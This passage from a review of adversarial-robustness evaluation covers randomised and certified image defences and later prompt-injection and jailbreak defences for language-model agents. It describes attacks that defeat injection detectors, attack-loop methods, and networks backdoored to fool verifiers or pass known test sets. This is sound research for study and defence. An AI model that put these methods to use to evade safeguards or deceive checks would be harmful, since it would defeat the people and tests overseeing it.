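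Averaging gradients has the same problem here as for randomised ensembles. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that different random purifications of an image can have different weak spots, so the average gradient may not point towards any of them. Its attack estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives those more weight. At a limit of 4 levels, it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 69.8% for PGD with ordinary averaging.

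New purification defences still use different tests. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim in using PGD with 20 averaged draws, on 512 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with averaging works better. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to keep its results comparable with those for adversarial training. But if AutoAttack is weaker against purification than against adversarially trained networks, the comparison favours purification.

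### How many draws a fair score needs

Some developers of randomised defences object that tests can understate the defences' robustness. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) cleaned images with 1,500 small random updates from a generative model, then averaged the classifier's logits over many separately cleaned copies. For some images, the label varied between runs when they averaged about 10 copies but was consistently correct with about 150. A test that averaged only 10 copies could therefore count an error as a successful attack even if the attack had not caused it.

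The risk grows when a tester checks the label after every step and stops at the first error. Suppose the defence mislabels an image 1% of the time purely by chance. Over 300 independent checks, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, even if the attack does nothing. Hill and colleagues therefore argue that testers should evaluate the average over all random draws, which gives one fixed label per image, and use enough copies to approximate it.

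Their argument is sound if the deployed system averages 150 copies, which would take 225,000 updates per image. If the system uses only one copy, its random errors are part of its behaviour, and a tester should count them. Hill and colleagues reported 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with averaged gradients. That may be too high, since ADP, which cleans images in a similar way, lost half its measured accuracy when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA with direct gradients.

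Random errors also help a real attacker who can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one success, for example to log in to an account. If the defence labels the image correctly with probability p on each independent try, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. An attack with a 5% chance per try therefore has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

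A single trial per image cannot reveal this risk. The test gives an accuracy of about 95% whether every image has a 5% chance of failing on each trial or 5% of the images always fail and the rest never do. An attacker gains from repeating a query only in the first case. Testers need to run each image many times and report how often it fails.

Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing with a version that used the same noise patterns for every prediction. The fixed version gave the same output each time the attacker resubmitted an input, while the random version's accuracy fell with repeated tries, even with the usual 100 noisy copies per prediction. Under PGD, the two versions were about equally robust once each prediction used five or more copies, so the protection came from combining several noisy copies and not from the unpredictability of the noise.

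Fixing the noise made a bigger difference with DiffPure. Accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD was 88% with random noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but alternating between three fixed patterns restored it to 88%. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The result also suggests that the attack was weak, because an attacker who knows all three patterns can average over them exactly. This makes fixing the noise a useful check, and Zhang and colleagues used it to trace most of the spikes in the 2024 ensemble's loss to random noise.

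Wang and colleagues measured the effect of repeated submissions on DiffPure at a limit of 4 levels.

| Attack on DiffPure | Average accuracy per submission | Images correct on every submission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 69.8% | 41.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 66.6% | 35.2% |

Changing the scoring rule lowered the result far more than improving the attack did. Even without an attack, almost a quarter of the images received a wrong label at least once, so an attacker could sometimes get a wrong label just by resubmitting an unaltered image. At a limit of 8 levels, 46.3% of the attacked images were misclassified on some submissions but not on others.

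In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) likewise blame the overstated results on inaccurate gradients and on tests that purify each adversarial image only once. A defender can reduce the risk from repeated submissions by taking a majority vote over several purifications. But their attack, adapted from a method for removing watermarks from AI-generated images, defeated purification even with such a vote.

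### Attackers with few queries

Randomness helps against black-box attackers who search for adversarial examples by trial and error. Lucas and colleagues accept that random noise makes these searches harder, and Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks do poorly against randomised defences.

Suppose a small change to the image lowers the correct label's score by 0.001, but the defence's random draws make the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), the attacker has to average 20,000 queries for the original image and 20,000 for the altered one. This single comparison takes 40,000 queries, eight times the 5,000 that Square Attack uses for its whole search. A service that limits or charges for queries could make such a search impractical.

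This protection disappears if the attacker can build adversarial examples on a copy of the model, or on a similar model, and queries the defended model only to submit them. Because the defence is random, an example that fails once may work when resubmitted.

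## What certificates do not cover, 2019–2026

Unlike the other randomised defences, randomised smoothing comes with a proof, so a better attack inside the certified radius cannot defeat it. Since 2019, researchers have instead looked for ways to fool certified classifiers without contradicting the proof, and for errors in the programs that compute the certificates.

### What a certificate says about a received image

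Suppose a certified classifier receives an image z and returns the label "cat" with a certified radius of 0.5. The certificate guarantees that every image within 0.5 of z also gets the label "cat". It does not guarantee that z shows a cat. It also does not guarantee that z is unaltered, because the classifier has no original image to compare it with.

A certificate of radius 0.5 at an input z rules out small alterations that changed the label. If z was made from an original that the classifier would have labelled differently, that original must be more than 0.5 away. But an attacker who made a larger alteration may have changed the label, and the certificate gives no way to detect this.

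Published figures for certified accuracy have a firmer basis than certificates for a deployed system's inputs, because researchers calculate them on test images that they know are unaltered and whose true labels they know. The operator of a deployed system does not know whether an input has been altered or what its true label is.

### Certificates for wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this gap. Their Shadow Attack makes changes that are larger than the certified radius but hard to notice, and it steers the image to a place where the classifier certifies the wrong label. For a wrong class t, it minimises

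L(x + δ, t) + λ₁ C(δ) + λ₂ TV(δ) + λ₃ D(δ)

L is low when the classifier is confident that the image belongs to class t, and the λs are fixed weights. The other terms make the change δ hard to notice without limiting its norm directly. C measures the average change in each colour channel. TV, the total variation, measures how much the change differs between neighbouring pixels, so keeping it low makes the change smooth. D measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ, so keeping it low means the attack mostly lightens or darkens areas rather than changing their colour.

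The attack on randomised smoothing averages L over 400 noisy copies of the image to push as many of them as possible towards the same wrong label, which produces a large certified radius. The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every validation image for which the smoothed classifier gave a label. The table shows the average certified radii.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
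|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones across their models and noise levels. This holds for their CIFAR-10 figures but not for their ImageNet figures at σ = 0.50 and 1.00, possibly because they tried only ten wrong classes on ImageNet, instead of all 999, to save computation. Even so, an operator who trusted any image with a radius above 0.3 would have accepted the average attacked image at σ = 0.50.

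The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, a training method based on interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the larger CIFAR-10 networks correctly labelled and certified 29% of natural images on average, but they also mislabelled and certified 33% of attacked images. At 2/255, the figure for attacked images is about 50% when inferred from the paper's table, but the figure given in its text is roughly 15%.

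Ghiasi and colleagues concede that all of these certificates are still "technically correct", because each guarantees only that nearby images get the same label, and they do. The attack shows that a large radius is poor evidence that a label is right. The paper includes example pictures, such as a black swan that the classifier labelled a hook, but reports no test with human viewers, so it is less certain how inconspicuous the changes are.

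Certificates can also help an attacker find smaller changes. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used them to guide an attack in two stages:

1. While the label is still correct, the certificate at the current image gives a distance within which no adversarial example exists. The attack jumps past that distance instead of searching inside it.
2. Once the label is wrong, the certificate at the altered image gives a distance that the attack can safely move back towards the original. If the altered image is 1.2 away from the original and has a radius of 0.25, the attack can move it to just over 0.95 away and the label will stay wrong. It then computes a new certificate and repeats the step.

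Cullen and colleagues report that their attack produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. These results are consistent with the proof because every successful example lies outside the original image's certified radius. They recommend keeping certificates and class probabilities confidential. Secrecy would hinder an attacker who can only query the system, but a white-box attacker can run the certification procedure without the operator's help.

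### Allowed changes that alter the true label

A certified model can also fail inside the certified radius by keeping its answer when the true class changes. If an attacker changes a picture of a 3 until people see a 5, the model's label should change too, but a certificate whose radius covers the change guarantees that it will not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for such inputs.

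A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) describes a more realistic case, an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel either black or white. This step removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust in ℓ∞. But it can also make two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 identical, and the classifier must then give them the same label.

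Jacobsen and colleagues also built an automatic attack that needs no access to any model. It takes a digit, searches the training images of other digits for the closest match after small shifts and rotations, and changes the original to look more like that match. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended the work to larger changes and a certified model. One of them altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the changes.

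Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. All forty agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, by any amount (median 25) | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
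| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The certified model came from another research group, with a proof that it was at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but matched the human labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as good as guessing.

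When a change of up to 0.3 led people to relabel a digit, robust models matched the new label less often than an undefended one did. The undefended network matched it 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained network never did. Training against larger changes made the problem worse.

Such models still do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST is much tidier than real handwriting. Its digits are centred and upright, and even the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. A feature like that survives large changes to the image and predicts the test labels, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on shifted and rotated digits as well, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

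A better choice of radius can only partly solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, both at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird. In the other, imperceptible random noise is spread over the picture. A classifier with a certified radius of 19 must give the pineapple image the same label as the original, while one with a smaller radius has no guarantee against the noise. A distance measure that always separated harmless changes from meaningful ones would avoid this dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

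How much this matters depends on the radius. A change of 0.4 is 102 levels out of 255, far more than the 8 levels usual for colour images. ImageNet certificates reach an ℓ2 radius of about 3, well short of 19, although hiding a small object takes a smaller change. On CIFAR-10, the problem may begin at a smaller radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25 levels reliably fooled people, and point out that some defences aim to resist changes of 32. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved robustness to invariance-based attacks while preserving robustness to ordinary ones.

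### Small guarantees for large images

Most ImageNet certificates cover changes much smaller than those in standard attacks. An ℓ2 certificate with radius R covers ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 0.33/255 per value. The usual limit for attacks on smaller images, 8/255, is about 24 times as large.

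| Images | Values per image | Change per value covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.33/255 |

Even a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet covers a change of slightly less than two levels everywhere.

Changing the type of noise cannot remove this limit. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, summarise results from three research groups. For ℓp norms with large p, a smoothed classifier that remains accurate on clean images cannot get a certified radius larger than a constant times

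d^(1/p − 1/2)

For the ℓ∞ norm, 1/p is zero and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as in the conversion above. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its limit is one-seventh as large. For the ℓ2 norm, the exponent is zero, so the formula gives no decline as d grows.

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that these limits apply only to certificates based solely on the class probabilities at the image itself. A certificate could also use the gradient and higher derivatives of those probabilities, which describe how they change as the image changes. With Gaussian noise, the full set of derivatives at one point determines the smoothed classifier everywhere, so a defender who knew them all could in principle work out exactly where the top class keeps more than half of the votes.

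Estimating derivatives from random samples takes a lot of computation, so the practical method uses only the gradient. It gave much larger certified radii for the ℓ1 norm and for ℓ2 changes to a single colour channel, but only small gains for general ℓ2 changes. The theoretical limits therefore do not prove that large ℓ∞ certificates are impossible, but this method did not come close to providing them for ImageNet.

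### Uneven losses across classes

A larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy mainly on certain classes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021), using base classifiers trained with the same amount of noise.

| Noise σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean radius, correctly labelled images | Mean radius, all images |
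|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The last column gives misclassified images a radius of zero. More noise raises the average radius of correctly classified images, but beyond σ = 0.50 the growing number of errors cancels the gain. In one example at σ = 1.00, the classifier recognised 68% of ships and 22% of cats.

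Smoothing shrinks the region of any class that other classes surround. Suppose each image has a single value, and the base classifier predicts "cat" between −1 and 1 and "ship" everywhere else. About 95% of the noisy copies of the midpoint stay in the cat region at σ = 0.5, 68% at σ = 1 and 49.5% at σ = 1.5. At that last noise level, the smoothed classifier predicts "ship" everywhere, even at the midpoint. In images with thousands of values, random noise nearly always moves a point away from the centre of its region, so a region of the same width disappears at much lower noise levels.

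Without training on noisy images, more than three quarters of the classes in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had an accuracy of zero at σ = 0.50. Such training helps, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that it does not always solve the problem. Certified accuracy is averaged over all classes, so a single figure hides the differences between them.

### Smoothing as a working defence

A working smoothed classifier only approximates the ideal one that the certificate describes, and how closely depends on the number of noisy copies of each image it uses. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, found that published work used from 100 to 100,000 copies per image. If all the copies agree, the largest radius that the usual procedure can certify is 1.50σ with 100 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000.

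When an image lies near a boundary between two classes, the working system gives it different labels from run to run, so it is unclear what counts as an adversarial example. Maho and colleagues propose adding a probability to the definition. For instance, an altered image is adversarial at level 80% if the system mislabels it at least 80% of the time.

One study tested three black-box attacks that see only the predicted label against a smoothed ImageNet classifier, using 200 images and up to 2,000 queries per image for each attack. The changes that fooled the classifier were at least 30 times larger than the certified radius. Using fewer noisy copies of each image made the classifier harder to attack but reduces the certified radius. With fewer copies, the classifier's answers are less consistent, which disrupts the binary search that all three attacks use to find the boundary between two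 classes. Adding more noise lowered accuracy without making the attacks noticeably harder.

The results suggest that the settings that give the best certificates are a poor choice against these attacks. The results do not show that the classifier is safe up to 30 times its certified radius, because the attacks were designed for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, and a white-box attacker can average over the noise.

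### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, a number has about seven significant digits, and adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A certification program can therefore report a radius slightly larger than the true one, and the network may not behave exactly as the proof assumes.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in this narrow gap. Ordinary attacks such as PGD miss them because the gap is so small. Their search has three steps:

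1. Find the direction in which the nearest class boundary lies.
2. Move the image in that direction by the full certified radius.
3. Try thousands of slightly different changes, each differing only in the last digits, until one stays within the radius and changes the label.

The table shows how often the search succeeded. With correct certificates, the rate would be zero, or at most 0.1% for smoothing.

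| Classifier and source of the certificate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | About 50% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, exact formula | Up to 23.2% |
| Very small MNIST network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% |
| Ordinary small MNIST network, mixed-integer solver | 15.8% |
| MNIST network with randomised smoothing | Up to 21.1% |

These rates overstate the error in the certificates, because the researchers measured the size of each change with the same rounded arithmetic. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on each change's true size, the rate fell to about 5% for random linear classifiers and to at most 0.16% for the MNIST ones. They did not repeat this stricter test on neural networks.

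The practical danger for such models is small, since an attacker who exceeds the radius by a tiny amount would usually succeed anyway. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not make certificates reliable, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error reached about 1,000. They instead calculate with ranges, as interval bound propagation does, and report the lower end of the final range as the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

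Randomised smoothing has a more serious weakness. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrate it on an image with a single pixel. Their base classifier answers 1 if

(x − 210/255) + 210/255 = x

and 0 otherwise. With real numbers the equation always holds, so the answer is always 1. With rounding, it holds for practically every noisy copy of the value 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore answers 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0. These points are 0.82 apart, yet the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255.

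Rounding breaks the proof's assumption that nearby images have nearly indistinguishable noisy copies, because the last digits of each noisy value contain traces of the original value. A single noisy value reveals little, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical image has a neighbour, differing by at most two levels per value, whose noisy copies overlap with its own at most about twice in ten million draws.

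Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that had 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test images at radius 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could attach such a classifier to an ordinary network and have it take over only on a known test set. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions.

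The repair draws the noisy image directly as whole pixel levels, using probabilities that the program calculates to very high precision, instead of adding noise to the image. This reduces the certified radius in the one-pixel example to 0.6, which is correct. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the program reused the same noise for all images. Results for ordinary networks barely changed. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, for example, certified accuracy was 60.0% instead of 60.2%. Published smoothing results for honestly trained networks are therefore probably close to correct, but a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier needs the repaired procedure.

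### Certificates for deployed networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* found the same contrast between ordinary and manipulated networks. It examined a formally verified certifier that computes without rounding but assumes that the network also computes without rounding. On three ordinary networks, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and none for any test image at the radii people normally use.

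An attacker who can edit the network can cause the certifier to issue false certificates. The attack adds a million to every output of the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic these changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.06 apart, so rounding removes finer detail. The edited MNIST network scored 98.33% on clean images, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of those the search found an image within that distance that the network labelled differently. Similar edits led to 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss examples.

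The paper's repair computes a limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere within the radius, then adds that limit to the lead the top score must have. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still took milliseconds per image. It certified almost as many images as the old one on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where extra measurements of the network made up most of the shortfall.

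Rounding also depends on the machine. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the result of a long sum can change with the order of the additions. That order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together, and sometimes from one run to the next. A property that a verifier correctly proves for the network as a mathematical function can therefore fail when the network runs on a particular computer.

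They hid backdoors in an MNIST network to show how far the two can differ. One backdoor used a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The result determined whether the network behaved normally. One network with this backdoor had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another backdoor depended on the order of addition. On one graphics processor setup, the network with that backdoor scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

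Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images for a network with a backdoor.

| Backdoor responds to | Configurations that detected it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 0 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 |

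The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments tested, so missing it matters less in practice than missing the precision backdoor. The four successes in the third row may have been luck, since the methods give no guarantee for arbitrary orders of addition.

These backdoors require an attacker who can alter the network before certification, so they matter most when a buyer or regulator relies on a certificate for someone else's model. Szász and colleagues offer no finished solution, but they expect that a practical verifier will need the precision, the rounding rules and the exact order of operations on the machine that runs the network. This would rule out machines where the order changes unpredictably. Networks that use fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors are easier to bound, are a possible alternative.

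## Language-model defences tested on fixed lists of attacks, 2023–2026

Certificates and attacks for image classifiers rely on a stated perturbation set, such as every change of up to 8 levels per pixel. Researchers who defend language models have no agreed equivalent, and they mostly work on two threats. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids, such as explain how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools to send messages, change files or make payments.

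Studies of jailbreaks and prompt injections report an attack success rate. For jailbreaks, this is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. For prompt injections, it is the share of test cases in which the model follows the planted instructions.

### What changed with text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how the move to language models made robustness harder to test in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. An attacker can usually send any text, so a tester has no limited set of changes to search. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output, but this reveals no new weakness.

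Automatic attacks are also weaker on text than on images. PGD relies on small changes to pixel values, but text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), which can only be replaced whole. The best-known gradient attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens, then tries many of them and keeps the best. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise 20 tokens.

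Skilled people have often found better attacks on language models than programs have, whereas programs did better with images. According to Rando and colleagues, many successful attacks use role play, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to turn into a loss function.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack has worked on a language model than on a classifier, because someone has to decide whether the text is harmful instead of checking whether a label is right. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so most researchers use another language model as the judge.

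For these reasons, researchers testing defences had no reliable, low-compute attack comparable to PGD. Nasr and colleagues found that most instead reused a static set of known attacks, ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget, or did both. Testing on a static set shows whether a defence stops texts that worked on earlier models, but not what happens when an attacker rewrites them. Nasr and colleagues consider these evaluations worse than those used in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

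Good automatic attacks are still scarce. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes research on them as underdeveloped. *RAISED* (October 2026) presents a prompt-injection defence and reports trying an attack that learns from rewards, but for most combinations of model and defence the reward stayed at zero, so the attack had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and claims robustness only to static attacks.

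### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported attacks on twelve defences chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. The study was later published at USENIX Security 2026.

| Group | Defences | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark which text to trust, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add protective text to the prompt |
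| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model further on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to block suspicious text |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check whose result should change if the text contains an attack |

In all the attacks, the attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop and picked the ones they expected to work best against each defence.

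1. Gradient attack: GCG, which they used only against RPO.
2. Reinforcement learning: a language model makes five attempts in each of 32 sessions per test case, and training then makes its more successful behaviour more likely. This model also received the methods section of the defence's paper.
3. Search: a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
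4. Human attackers: over 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO, where GCG reached 96%. It reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, a detector that had missed almost no attacks in its original paper. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. The search attack raised this to 96%.

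The training defences failed because their developers had trained the models on attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak. Single-step adversarial training had failed for images in much the same way.

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases with several underlying models. The table gives attack success rates for two of these models, and the share of ordinary tasks that the first model completed without an attack.

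| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
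| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

According to the study's text, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time. The 1% seems to come from tests in which Spotlighting protected MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

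The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a success rate of zero on that model is not evidence that a defence works. Some defences did help against the search attack. Spotlighting lowered its success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a difference that chance would not easily explain with 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues believe that the attack would also defeat these combinations with a larger budget, but they did not test this.

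PIGuard was the most resistant detector on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 71%, but it also blocked a lot of harmless text. With PIGuard installed, the agent completed just over half as many ordinary tasks as before.

Knowing about the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had MELON's paper and code.

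### People compared with automated search

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours the human attackers because it counts a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded. Up to about 500 people attempted each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two participants did worse than the search. It is therefore unclear whether a typical skilled attacker does better than the search. But a tester who relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses in about nine of the 29 scenarios.

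The contest does not show how much each defence helped, because participants differed widely in skill and effort and did not all attempt the same challenges. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, but Spotlighting probably did not make the model easier to attack.

### Limits of the twelve-defence study

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks differ and the success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. Results are often hard to compare across this field. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single set of safety tests in consistent use. Organisations differ in their threat models, the number of attempts they allow and how they judge success.

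Nasr and colleagues tested most defences one at a time, although real systems often combine several. They also tested MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training, behind each detector. With PIGuard as the detector, the search succeeded 64% of the time on MetaSecAlign and 61% on ordinary Llama 3.3, so the extra training added no visible protection. They left out defences that set an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their design makes most of the chosen attacks impossible.

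They also set no limit on computing power and showed the attacker each detector's confidence score. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoDojo* that the results therefore establish whether a defence is breakable "in principle", not how well it would work against a typical attacker. Someone who plants text in a hotel review normally sees neither the detector's score nor the agent's reasoning. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

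This objection is reasonable for some uses, since a company that wants to reduce crude attacks may not need a defence that withstands experts. But the attackers in the study were less extreme than "unrestricted" suggests. The median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini. Protect AI and Meta, the maker of PromptGuard, also publish their detectors for download, so an attacker can compute the detectors' scores without access to the target system.

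### Weaker attackers, same pattern

Ma and colleagues tested the objection by building a much weaker attacker. It has no information about which defence is in use and receives only the success rate of each planted text. A language model uses the results so far to generate a possible explanation for why some texts worked better than others, then writes a new one. It does this six times, and the same text has to work for several different user requests.

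They tested ten defences on five main models. The table gives some of their AgentDojo results for the model GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
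| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |

The adaptive attack made the most difference against the defences that had looked strongest. It scored slightly lower than the static attack in the first three rows because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new text each time. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better.

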